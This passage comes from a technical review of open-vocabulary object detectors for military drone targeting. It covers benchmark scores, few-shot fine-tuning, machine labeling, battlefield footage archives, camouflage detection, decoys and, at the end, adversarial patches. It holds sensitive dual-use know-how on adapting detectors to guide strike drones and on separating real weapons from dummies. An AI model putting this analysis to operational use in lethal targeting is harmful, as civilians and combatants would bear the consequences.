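|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 70.8 | 3.2 | 66.0 | 5.8 |
| YOLO-World | 70.2 | 8.0 | not reported | not reported |
| CastDet (2024) | 65.7 | 45.2 | 60.3 | 29.2 |
| SOAR (2026) | 74.3 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 29.5 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World learned the labeled types well, but this barely helped them detect the other types. CastDet and SOAR did much better on these held-out types, probably because both use RemoteCLIP, which had already learned to match many names to overhead images, and also learn from unlabeled overhead images. A type counts as held out if the detector got no labeled boxes for it, so RemoteCLIP may well have trained on captioned pictures of held-out types such as airports.

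Progress since CastDet has been mostly on the object types used in training. SOAR scored higher than CastDet on these types, by 8.6 points on DIOR and 14.2 on DOTA, but its scores on held-out types were 0.3 points lower on one dataset and 0.3 higher on the other. Results also vary widely by type. SOAR scored 70.2 on basketball courts, which have distinctive markings, and 17.5 on windmills, which are thin and look very different from above.

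Yang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar collections come closest to military use. One collection divides vehicles into classes such as "armored fighting vehicle" and "small military vehicle", and another divides ships into classes such as "destroyer" and "frigate". VisDrone, the set of Chinese city scenes, adds images taken by drones from lower altitudes. The table gives AP50 for detectors that had apparently all been trained on LAE-1M but not on these collections.

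| Detector | Prompt | Military vehicles | Warships | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Text | 10.4 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| LAE-DINO | Text | 4.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| RS-MPOD | Text | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| RS-MPOD | 32 exemplars per type | 22.0 | 14.7 | 5.5 |
| RS-MPOD | Text and exemplars | 19.5 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

LAE-DINO beat Grounding DINO on LAE-80C but did worse on all three. The VisDrone column also shows that "overhead" covers several different views. Training on images from satellites and high-flying aircraft helped little with images from a drone looking down at an angle from a lower height, so an armed force might need separate training data for each view.

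On military vehicles and warships, exemplars scored roughly twice as high as the best text result, and adding text to the exemplars made the results worse. On LAE-80C, where the names were familiar, text scored 23.1 and exemplars 20.1. So exemplars seem most useful for types whose names the detector has not learned to connect with overhead images, which probably include most new military equipment.

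Exemplar-based detection also needs more than one picture of each object type to work well. With only one per type, RS-MPOD's score on LAE-80C fell to 14.3, and most of the gain from adding pictures came by the eighth. Eight overhead pictures of a common truck are easy to get, but there may be only one of a covered launcher that appeared yesterday.

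## Adapting a detector with few human labels

When a new prompt fails to find a changed target, the operators may still have a few pictures of it. They can use these as exemplars without changing the detector's weights, or label them and fine-tune the detector. They can also have a large open-vocabulary model draw boxes on thousands of unlabeled images, then train a small detector on those images. This last method, called machine labeling, produces new weights with little human labeling.

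### A benchmark chosen to defeat class names

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 100 public datasets with 564 object types and 164,149 images. The datasets include X-rays, thermal images, aerial photographs and pictures of factory defects. Many of the object names, such as acronyms or the volleyball terms "block" and "set", mean little without context.

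The team, from Roboflow and Carnegie Mellon University, chose datasets that a model could not solve from class names alone, which partly explains the low zero-shot scores. An ordinary truck would be easier to prompt for than most of these objects, but an improvised cover with no name might be just as hard.

In the few-shot test, each detector trained on one dataset at a time, with ten labeled examples of each type, or about 56 examples for an average dataset. The table gives AP and includes results from *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a better way to fine-tune Grounding DINO. YOLOv8 and LW-DETR are fast closed-set detectors.

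| Detector | Labels used | Aerial | Industrial | Medical | All 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | None | 21.8 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| SAM 3 | None | 20.7 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| YOLOv8 (medium) | Ten per type | 18.2 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 23.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Ten per type | 31.8 | 37.5 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| SAM 3 | Ten per type | 33.9 | 39.7 | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| Grounding DINO, improved fine-tuning | Ten per type | 41.5 | 46.7 | 25.8 | 41.9 |
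| YOLOv8 (medium) | A tenth of the training images | 36.8 | 51.9 | 31.5 | 41.7 |
| YOLOv8 (medium) | All | 52.4 | 64.9 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| LW-DETR (medium) | All | 55.2 | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 |

Ten examples per type doubled Grounding DINO's score, and the improved method raised it to the level of a YOLOv8 trained on a tenth of the images. Small detectors trained on all the labels still scored much higher. The difference was greatest on medical images, which look least like web photographs.

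SAM 3's zero-shot score is the most surprising, because the model beat Grounding DINO by 25 points on LVIS but scored slightly lower than it here. Much of the recent progress on everyday photographs therefore did not carry over to unfamiliar images, at least when the models were given only the objects' names.

An armed force's results on a single target would be less predictable than these averages. Robicheaux and colleagues trained small YOLOv8 detectors ten times on the same examples, changing only the random settings, and scores on a single dataset had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Results also depend on which examples are used. In a test on street scenes, five selected examples per type gave an AP of 18.3, while ten random ones gave 17.2. But selecting those five meant training on many candidate sets and checking each against labeled images, whereas soldiers have to use whatever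 pictures they can get.

### Exemplars without training

Giving a detector example images is quicker than training new weights, but on these datasets the examples often didn't help. MQ-GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector that accepts text and images, scored 12.0 with the names of the object types alone, 6.2 with ten example images per type alone, and 12.0 with both.

Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *DetPO* for general-purpose VLMs on 20 of the 100 datasets. Adding example images to the class names and written instructions lowered the score of one version of Qwen3-VL from 11.4 to 7.0 and raised Gemini 3 Pro's only from 23.0 to 23.9. They suspect the models could not use the extra material because their training prompts had such a rigid format. The fast detector YOLOE did benefit, scoring 9.2 with class names and 13.2 with example images, though both scores are low.

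Gare and colleagues made better use of the examples by turning them into text. In their method, a VLM describes the object, searches the labeled examples using that description, and revises the description based on its mistakes. It broadens the description after a miss, as when it deleted "black jersey" after missing a volleyball player, and narrows it after a false alarm, as when it added "actively jumping" in the same example. This automates much of what Draper's users had to do by trial and error.

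With an extra step that rescores each box, the method raised the score of a larger Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 21.6 and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 23.8 to 26.3. Fine-tuned Grounding DINO scored 33.4 on the same datasets. On aerial images, Gemini's score fell from 27.0 to 26.2 with the rewritten prompts. Refining a prompt can take about as much computing as training a specialized detector. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may now be smaller.

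On CD-FSOD, a benchmark of six datasets that range from cartoons to satellite images, *FSOD-VFM* (Feng et al., 2026) reached 31.6 AP with ten examples per type and no training. Earlier training-free methods reached 21.4, and Yu and colleagues reached 47.9 by fine-tuning.

Exemplars worked better in Yang and colleagues' tests on overhead images, where scores for military vehicles and warships were roughly double the best scores with text. On military aircraft, their detector scored 4.6 AP50 with text, 11.2 with 32 exemplars per type and 6.7 with both. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues had trained their exemplar encoder on a large set of overhead images, so it already represented the features that distinguish objects seen from above.

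Blending a good exemplar with a name the model handles poorly can make results worse, as in the drop from 11.2 to 6.7. *SetOPD* (2026) instead uses each kind of prompt to produce separate candidates, and the model then evaluates all the candidates together. Across 11 sources of overhead images, this worked better than merging the prompts into one embedding.

### Fine-tuning on one to ten examples

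A large detector fine-tuned on ten pictures can easily memorize them. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues first freeze the encoder and train the rest of the detector, then unfreeze everything once progress levels off. Their detector, Grounding DINO, normally refines its boxes through six layers in sequence. They instead run the last five side by side and average the results, so that the layers' errors partly cancel out.

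The table shows their AP on four of the six CD-FSOD datasets and the average for all six.

| Dataset | No examples | One per type | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons of everyday objects | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Fish | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Aerial and satellite images (DIOR) | 5.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Industrial defects | 1.2 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| All six datasets | 20.8 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

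A striped truck seen from the ground is arguably most like the cartoons, since it is a familiar object in an unusual style. The detector recognized many of the cartoon objects without examples, and ten examples added 11 points. The same truck seen from a satellite is more like the DIOR images, where examples helped much more, presumably mostly because the detector learned the overhead view.

The special training method helped mainly when examples were scarce. Its average gain over simpler fine-tuning was 4.1 points with one example per type but only 0.8 with ten.

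Fine-tuning also has a drawback that these scores don't show. Yu and colleagues mixed the test images of five datasets and ran each fine-tuned detector on all of them, so most images contained none of its targets. Every version lost accuracy because it reported false alarms with high confidence, and the problem was worse with fewer examples. Their own method reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. A detector tuned on ten pictures could therefore score well on images of the target and still do badly on a military sensor's frames, most of which contain no target.

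A 2026 contest gives a clearer idea of when a detector needs examples at all. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on underwater scenes, cars filmed from drones and close-ups of car damage. The 15 teams in the open track could use any pretrained model, while the four in the restricted track could use only COCO as source data. The table averages AP over all teams in each track.

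| Images | Open track, one example | Open track, ten | Restricted track, one example | Restricted track, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater scenes | 29.0 | 35.8 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| Cars from a drone | 56.3 | 57.8 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| Car damage | 29.4 | 39.4 | 18.8 | 34.1 |

Teams with broadly pretrained models gained almost nothing from extra examples of cars. The overall winner scored 59.23 on cars with one, five and ten examples, so it probably did not use the extra ones. Car damage has less consistent shapes and names, and going from one example to ten raised even the strongest models' scores by ten points. For an ordinary truck in new paint, an operator should therefore first check whether the existing model still recognizes it. New labels are more likely to help when a target looks unlike anything the model already recognizes.

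In all these tests, the examples and the test images showed the same kinds of object, and nobody changed the objects in between the way an adversary would. The scores therefore measure how well a detector learns a new appearance, but not how long that learning stays useful.

### What the contest winners added

Roboflow100-VL also has a yearly contest on 20 of its datasets, with ten examples per type. Ordinary fine-tuning of Grounding DINO scored 33.3 on this subset, the same as on the full benchmark, so the two seem about equally hard. The 2025 winner scored 50.1 overall and 42.8 on medical images, where the fine-tuned Grounding DINO scored 23.3.

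The South Korean company Superb AI won in 2026 with 53.9, ahead of a team from Fudan University and Lenovo with 51.6. *How ZERO Won the CVPR 2026 Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge*, by the company's chief executive, Kim (2026), describes the system, which uses a model the company sells. The software first tried alternative names for each object and kept those that improved accuracy. It also used only some of the ten exemplars, because using all ten could add noise or bias. After fine-tuning, a small second model checked the label on each confident detection.

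The winning score is within six points of the best fully trained detector on the larger benchmark, although that detector was much smaller. But Superb AI used more labeled data than "ten examples" suggests, because it tuned its settings on separate labeled validation images. It then combined three versions of its model and ran them on enlarged, flipped and tiled copies of each image. This approach could suit an analyst working through satellite images, but it would be hard to run on a small drone.

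The contest now also has a separate track that bans gradient-based fine-tuning, the usual way of updating a model's weights (Roboflow, *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026*, 2026). Chinese research groups took the first two places in that track (Kim, *Three Years of the Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge*, 2026).

### Detectors that fit on a drone

The models that adapt best from a few examples are mostly too slow to run on board. In Tsourveloudis's comparison, Grounding DINO, LLMDet and OWLv2 processed 3.2, 3.4 and 8.5 frames a second, against 52.1 for YOLO-World and 65.3 for YOLOE. YOLO-World and YOLOE are also much smaller, with 60 million and 26 million weights, against 218 million for Grounding DINO.

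Suppose a drone moves at 20 meters a second and its camera covers 100 meters of road ahead, so each truck stays in view for five seconds. In that time, Grounding DINO would process 16 frames and YOLO-World 260. If the drone's processor were ten times slower than the one in the test, Grounding DINO would process only one or two frames and YOLO-World 26. A slow detector might still manage a search, but it could not guide a final approach, because the target's position changes from one moment to the next.

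YOLO-World is fast, but it found only 1.5% of the objects in Tsourveloudis's aerial test. YOLOv8, a small detector, scored 18.2 on the aerial datasets in Roboflow100-VL after fine-tuning on ten examples per type, less than Grounding DINO scored with none. A small model starts with less general knowledge, so it needs more labels, which machine labeling is meant to supply.

### Machine labels for a small detector

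A typical pipeline starts by adapting a large model to the new target with a better prompt, some exemplars or a few labeled images. The large model then runs on a server, where speed matters less, and draws boxes on a big collection of unlabeled images. Software discards the low-confidence boxes, and a small detector trains on the rest. Only the small detector runs on the drone.

Superb AI also used machine labels in its winning system, though to fine-tune its own large model. The company's detector and SAM 3 proposed boxes, and a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL labeled each high-confidence box or rejected it as unknown. The machine labels also addressed a common problem with few-shot data, in which people have labeled only some of the objects in an image and the detector learns to treat the rest as background. Kim credits all the stages together, so the result does not show how much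 the machine labels contributed.

Robicheaux and colleagues measured the effect of machine labels directly, but with a small detector rather than a large open-vocabulary model. They trained a YOLOv8 on a tenth of the images, used it to label the rest, and trained a new YOLOv8 on everything. AP rose from 41.7 to 42.9, compared with 56.4 when all the images had human labels. They write that the approach reaches nearly 80% of full performance with 10% of the labels, which roughly matches the actual 76%, but training on the human labels alone had already reached 74%. A stronger labeler would probably add more, because its labels would contain information that the small detector lacks.

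In the restricted track of the NTIRE contest, the winning team also generated the images, using an image generator to produce underwater scenes from text and a VLM to label them. Both tools had presumably been trained on far more than COCO. Qiu and colleagues see the result as a sign that such a pipeline works, but the runner-up scored higher on the underwater images, and the winner's lead came mainly from the images of cars.

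A labeler's mistakes carry over to the small detector. Suppose 1,000 unlabeled frames each show one striped truck, and the labeler has a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9. It boxes 600 of the trucks and about 67 other things. The small detector then trains on the other 400 trucks as background, which teaches it to ignore striped trucks. A labeler tuned on a few pictures may also draw boxes in empty frames, given the overconfidence that Yu and colleagues found.

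People can correct the boxes, but this takes time. Robicheaux and colleagues spent 1,693 hours, or about 37 seconds per image, labeling, reviewing and preparing datasets that already came with labels.

Machine labeling makes retraining less work but not much rarer, because the detector on the drone still depends on how targets looked in its training data. A new cover can still make it fail and require another round of retraining. In the earlier example of a cover that changes every week, cutting the fix from three days to one would raise the share of time the model is current from 29% to 57%, but the force would still have to retrain every week. Retraining might become somewhat rarer if developers used machine labels to train on many more kinds of cover in advance, but they would need images of those covers.

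### Demand for footage from the battlefield

Armed forces and their suppliers are still seeking large amounts of in-domain data. In June 2026, the American company Enabled Intelligence began offering labeled drone footage from Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train their own models on the collection of more than 500,000 hours. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, said real footage includes weather, terrain and unpredictable events that a simulation cannot replicate. Kant has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible given how much the detectors' scores fell on unfamiliar kinds of image.

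At one frame per second, 500,000 hours of video contains 1.8 billion images. Checking them all at 37 seconds each would take more than 18 million hours. The company describes the footage as labeled and validated, which probably means it labeled only a selection of frames or had software do much of the work.

Ukraine is also sharing its own archive. In March 2026, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukrainian and allied companies could train models on millions of drone videos (DroneXL, 2026). A ministry center manages the data, and the companies cannot take the videos away. The recordings include targets taking evasive action, which ordinary photo collections rarely show. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of footage and grows by over five terabytes a day. *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI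 Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (OECD, 2026) reports that by August, Ukraine had also opened Avengers Labs, a platform for training drone models on labeled battlefield footage, to domestic defense companies.

Government spending is stronger evidence of demand for labeling than a seller's claims. In 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded Enabled Intelligence a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for training computer vision models. The agency signed it before SAM 3 came out, so it does not show how much labeling the agency would order today. Besides teaching a detector new objects, the data can also be used to test models and train them to follow moving targets.

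Even a huge archive mostly shows how targets looked in the past. Images added each day are more useful for adapting to a new cover, but someone has to find the few relevant frames among terabytes of data. A large open-vocabulary detector could help with that search even if most of its detections were wrong, because an analyst who needs only ten good pictures can discard the rest.

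## Camouflaged objects and decoys

Searching an archive for pictures of a new vehicle cover works only if the detector can already find some of the covered vehicles. Camouflage hides real vehicles from that search, and decoys fill the results with false ones. A better detector can in principle overcome camouflage, but decoys are a different problem because a good dummy tank looks like a tank, and a detector that labels it "tank" has correctly matched the word to the picture.

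### Finding hidden objects and naming them

The main benchmark for open-vocabulary models on camouflage is OVCamo, introduced in *Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Its 11,483 images come from public collections and show 75 types of object, mostly animals that blend into their surroundings. Models can train on 7,713 images of 14 types, and the test uses 3,770 images of the other 61. A model has to outline the hidden object pixel by pixel and pick its name from a list. The usual score, cIoU, measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives no credit if the name is wrong.

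General-purpose models did badly. The best of the six that Pang and colleagues tested, SAN, scored 0.319. Fine-tuning it on OVCamo's 14 training types lowered its score to 0.204, probably because the model lost some of its general knowledge. Pang and colleagues' own model, OVCoser, scored 0.443. They kept its CLIP encoder unchanged and trained only the parts around it.

One test separated naming errors from outlining errors by giving OVCoser the true outlines, so that it only had to name the objects. Its score rose to 0.701. Wrong names therefore account for about 0.30 of the 0.56 by which OVCoser had originally fallen short of a perfect score, and faulty outlines account for the rest.

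A model names a camouflaged object more accurately when it is given the object's location. Prompted with only the name of each object type, CLIP correctly named 53.8% of the objects from the whole image and 67.1% from the area inside the true outline. Adding phrases such as "camouflaged to blend in with its surroundings" to the prompt raised the second figure to 70.4%.

*Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) improved both steps and reached 0.568. Given the true outline, its model named 78.6% of the objects correctly, and the right name was among its top five guesses 95% of the time. Such a short list could be very useful to an analyst but less so to a drone, which has to act on one name.

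*Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (2026) raised the score of Zhao and colleagues' model to 0.584 by changing its training. In *ViCo-SAM3*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger increase, to 0.773, from adding trainable modules to SAM 3.

| Model | cIoU on OVCamo | Has to name the object |
|---|---|---|
| SAN, no camouflage training | 0.319 | Yes |
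| OVCoser (2023) | 0.443 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | 0.568 | Yes |
| The same model, trained differently (2026) | 0.584 | Yes |
| SAM 3, no camouflage training | 0.552 | Probably not |
| ViCo-SAM3 (2026) | 0.773 | Probably not |

The last column is an inference from the numbers. One of OVCamo's other measures counts a wrongly named object as a complete error, so OVCoser had an error of 0.297 even with perfect outlines. By that measure, ViCo-SAM3's error of 0.015 would mean it almost never picked a wrong name, whereas Zhao and colleagues' model was wrong about a fifth of the time. One version of ViCo-SAM3 reached 0.765 with the prompt "a photo", which names no object. The most likely explanation is that the test scored SAM 3 and ViCo-SAM3 on outlines alone. With perfect naming, Zhao and colleagues' model would have scored roughly 0.72 (0.568 divided by 0.786), so the progress in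 finding hidden objects is much smaller than it looks.

Training SAM 3 on 14 types of camouflaged object raised its score on 61 other types in the OVCamo benchmark from 0.552 to 0.773. Spotting camouflage seems to be partly a general skill, so an armed force might not have to teach it to a model again for every new target. However, every OVCamo image contains a hidden object, so the benchmark does not penalize a model that always outlines something. Such a model would produce false alarms on drone video, which is mostly empty.

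Tests with bounding boxes support the same conclusion. *SDDF* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 40 object types for training and 47 new ones. Without camouflage training, YOLO-World scored far lower on camouflaged objects than on the same types in LVIS. After training on the 40 types, the paper's best detector reached 56.4 AP across all 87. Adding labels for the other 47 raised this only to 59.4, although the averages do not show how well the detector did on the new types alone. The detectors also had detailed descriptions of each type, which a VLM had derived from the benchmark's own pictures. Anyone facing a new camouflage cover would first need pictures of it to get descriptions that good.

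### Real vehicles under foliage and netting

Results on insects that look like bark are an imperfect guide to detecting a howitzer under a net. OVCamo also includes pictures from a collection of camouflaged people, but its published scores average over all types. A second test at the Dutch organization TNO is a better guide because it used photographs of real camouflaged military vehicles (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*).

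Researchers fine-tuned a version of Grounding DINO on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 pictures of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. Its average precision (AP) fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

Most of this loss came from failing to name the vehicles correctly. The pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and Stein and colleagues write that the vehicles were generally still clearly visible. Six of the seven types have tracks, a hull, a turret and a barrel, and camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. A broad prompt such as "vehicle" might therefore have found most of the vehicles, but Stein and colleagues do not report testing one.

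To recover the lost accuracy, the team used image generators, guided by text descriptions, to add camouflage to the 360 training pictures. This produced 1,080 new pictures, and people checked the boxes and removed pictures with errors such as a missing or enlarged barrel. For comparison, the team also drew black bars across the vehicles. The table shows the AP of each version, with results for Qwen, the better of the two image generators.

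| Test images | Trained on plain vehicles | With black bars added | With generated camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Training on generated images of camouflaged vehicles recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy without any real pictures of such vehicles, and did not reduce accuracy on uncamouflaged ones. This shortens the slowest part of retraining, the wait for pictures of the changed target. The open vocabulary is useful in the image generator as well as the detector, since a developer can describe a new cover in words and train on the resulting images.

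Generated pictures helped only when the generator could already depict the cover. Branches and nets are common in ordinary photographs, but multispectral camouflage is not, and the generator's poor imitations lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9. The team then fine-tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures with and without multispectral camouflage. When the fine-tuned generator supplied half the training set, the score rose to 79.8, but the average over all camouflage dropped from 69.9 to 64.9. For an unfamiliar cover, a developer would again need a handful of real pictures, this time to fine-tune the generator.

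These results come from one detector and a small set of web images. They also provide little evidence about camouflage at long range, where the main difficulty may be finding the vehicle at all.

### Why a wider vocabulary does not expose a dummy

An open-vocabulary detector compares an object's appearance with the usual appearance of things a word describes. Whether a tank is real depends on what it is made of and what it can do, and a camera records these only when they affect the tank's appearance. A dummy that matches "tank" will also match "T-72" or "armored vehicle" if its maker copied the right details. Adding words to the vocabulary helps a detector find more kinds of object but gives it no new evidence about any of them.

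Some simple mathematics shows how far a better prompt can help. Let r₁ be the embedding of a real tank, r₂ that of a dummy and t that of any prompt, all of length 1. The two scores can then differ by no more than the distance between the two images' embeddings:

|r₁ · t − r₂ · t| ≤ ‖r₁ − r₂‖.

If the image features of a real tank and a dummy are 0.1 apart and the tank scores 0.80 on a prompt, the dummy scores at least 0.70, however the operator words the prompt. This limit does not apply exactly to models such as Grounding DINO, in which the prompt alters the image features before the comparison, but these models still give identical pictures identical scores for the same prompt.

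A prompt can help distinguish decoys from real vehicles only if it names a visible difference that the encoder represents. Inflatable tanks may have seams or sagging barrels, and a dummy delivered by truck leaves no track marks. An operator could add "inflatable tank" as a second prompt and discard whatever matches it better than "tank". The adversary can respond by hiding the seams, stiffening the barrel or driving a real tank past the site to leave tracks. Each fix takes some effort, but the operator may not notice when a prompt stops working, because a dummy labeled as a tank looks like a correct detection until somebody inspects it.

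Retraining can do more than prompting because it can increase the distance between r₁ and r₂ even when nobody can describe the difference in words. But it needs reliably labeled pictures of both real and dummy vehicles, and the labeler must know which is which from some source other than the picture.

### How well detectors separate near-identical types

Benchmarks of very similar products show how well today's detectors can use small visible differences. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduced 3F-OVD, a test with 598 types of car filmed in traffic and 121 retail products photographed in a laboratory. Each type has one written description, which the detector must apply to every image. The table compares 3F-OVD with the car-model test by Li and colleagues, with all scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

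| Test | Number of types | Best AP without training on the types | Best AP after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3F-OVD, cars | 598 | 0.1 | 38.7 |
| 3F-OVD, retail products | 121 | 2.0 | 96.2 |
| Li and colleagues' car models | 189 | 0.9 | 86.0 |

The pictures in 3F-OVD showed differences between car models, but detectors could use them only after training on those models. A detector prompted with a description of an inflatable tank's seams might likewise fail to recognize the decoy without similar training, even if the adversary has done nothing to hide the seams.

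The near-zero scores in 3F-OVD exaggerate the weakness, though. The testers let Grounding DINO treat each word of a description as a separate class, so when a description mentioned lettering on a package, the model drew boxes around lettering. In one picture of traffic, another detector, ViLD, drew a box around the same car wheel for all 598 descriptions. All three open-vocabulary detectors in the test predate SAM 3. An operator who typed a short phrase into a current model would probably do better.

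Li and colleagues' work suggests that much of the problem lies in how a detector combines words. Grounding DINO scores an object against each piece of text and then merges the scores, so the results for "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV" come mostly from the same pieces. Li and colleagues replaced this with one embedding for the whole name. After the same training on the cars, AP was 14.5 with the word-by-word method and 70.6 with whole names. It reached 86.0 when training compared every object with all 189 names.

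Suppose a detector searching for decoys scores each object separately for "inflatable" and "tank", averages the two scores, and reports any object whose average is above 0.35.

| Object | "inflatable" | "tank" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tank | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Real tank | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The detector reports both the dummy and the real tank as inflatable tanks, because the real one strongly matches the "tank" half of the prompt. An operator who used the prompt to discard dummies would discard real tanks too. Discarding only objects that match "inflatable tank" better than "tank" would keep both, because each scores 0.9 on "tank", which is higher than its average. Whole-name embeddings remove the averaging problem, but Li and colleagues' detector needed labeled pictures of the cars to reach its high scores, and an equivalent for decoys would need labeled pictures of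 dummies.

None of these benchmarks includes decoys, so they do not measure how often a VLM would mistake an inflatable tank for a real one. Cars are an easier case in one respect, because carmakers do not disguise one model as another. A direct test would use the same camera to film real vehicles and decoys of the same type at several distances, then repeat the trial after the decoys' makers had improved them.

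### Painted bombers, inflatable tanks and dummy soldiers

The bomber silhouettes that Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 are about the simplest decoys possible. From directly above, a painted bomber can have the right outline and size. But it has no height, so it casts no shadow, and its shape does not change as a real aircraft's would when the camera moves. A user could describe the difference in a prompt such as "aircraft painted on the ground". Russia could also paint a shadow, but it would be in the right place for only a short part of the day.

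Inflatable decoys avoid these weaknesses because they are three-dimensional. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of "combat aircraft", helicopters, tanks, air defense systems and other weapons, mostly from China, under a customs code that suggests they are made of plastic sheeting. Some decoys now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. The import figures are good evidence that Russia is buying decoys on a large scale, but they do not show how often the decoys work. If a decoy imitates heat well, a thermal camera will no longer be enough to tell whether a suspicious tank is real.

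Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes footage from November 2026 of mannequins in military gear at improvised roadside positions in occupied Ukraine. They imitated the Russian mobile teams that shoot down drones. Ukraine had been attacking those teams since at least May. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, thought the mannequins were likely meant to fool AI drones that find and attack targets on their own. This is plausible, but a mannequin could also fool a person watching a poor video feed, and the footage does not show any drone attacking one.

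A mannequin in uniform matches "soldier" well in a single frame but much less well over a minute of video, because it doesn't move. Draper's recognizer links detections across frames but averages their scores for each type, which would increase its confidence about a mannequin that looks the same in every frame. To tell the two apart, a system would have to look specifically for movement, and even that could fail because a soldier on watch may stand still for some time.

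Russia also uses decoys to draw attention away from camouflaged equipment. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone operators found a deliberately visible dummy launcher near real equipment that was much better hidden. This exploits the way detectors rank their results, since they give the exposed dummy a high score and the hidden equipment a low score or none.

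Suppose an area contains 20 hidden launchers and 20 visible dummies. A detector finds 8 of the real launchers and 19 of the dummies, so its precision is 8/27, or 0.30. Lowering the threshold so that it finds 14 of the real launchers and all 20 dummies raises precision to 14/34, or 0.41, before counting any new false alarms from bushes and sheds. An operator who checks only the most confident detections would still see mostly dummies. Better camouflage detection would help by finding more of the real launchers, even though it would not expose the dummies.

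### Deceiving the whole targeting chain

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deception now has to target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and runs a company that develops decoys, so he has relevant experience but also a commercial interest. His main battlefield example is a fake radio call in January 2025 that drew enemy soldiers out of a bunker. The call deceived people, and Maurin acknowledges that he has not observed the proposed effect on automated classifiers.

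In Maurin's account, a new decoy may work during a "window of first exposure", but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognize it. Even then, he suggests, the decoy may take up analysts' attention or computing time before the system rejects it. Both effects are hypotheses. If they are right, the value of retraining depends on how quickly an army can confirm that some targets were fake, for example by inspecting a strike's aftermath, and on how cheaply the adversary can then change the design.

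Maurin judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more attacking it than it cost to build, and whether it gives friendly forces more freedom to act. In the air, Russia mixes armed drones with foam and wooden decoys that carry a lens to enlarge their radar signature. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded in part with an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. At that price, shooting at a decoy can cost less than building one, so distinguishing decoys from armed drones matters less.

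The same reasoning applies only partly on the ground. A $6,000 attack drone may be worth spending on a launcher that could be a decoy, but a drone that hits a decoy can no longer hit the real launcher nearby. Where civilians use the same roads, an army cannot make up for poor recognition by attacking everything that resembles a target.

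## Eleven models tested with adversarial patches

Unlike camouflage or a decoy, an adversarial patch is a pattern designed to fool a particular model. A defender might therefore hope that a broadly trained model that accepts text input is harder to fool than a small closed-set detector.

Earlier tests of open-vocabulary detectors mostly covered milder problems than adversarial patches. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) showed that OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO lose accuracy on drawings, cartoons and degraded photographs, but it did not test patches. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five VLMs small enough to run on a robot or vehicle. Each model had to find a person wearing a patch. The researchers optimized a separate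 patch against each model, with full access to its weights, and used that patch on every image shown to that model.

### Separating the pattern from the square

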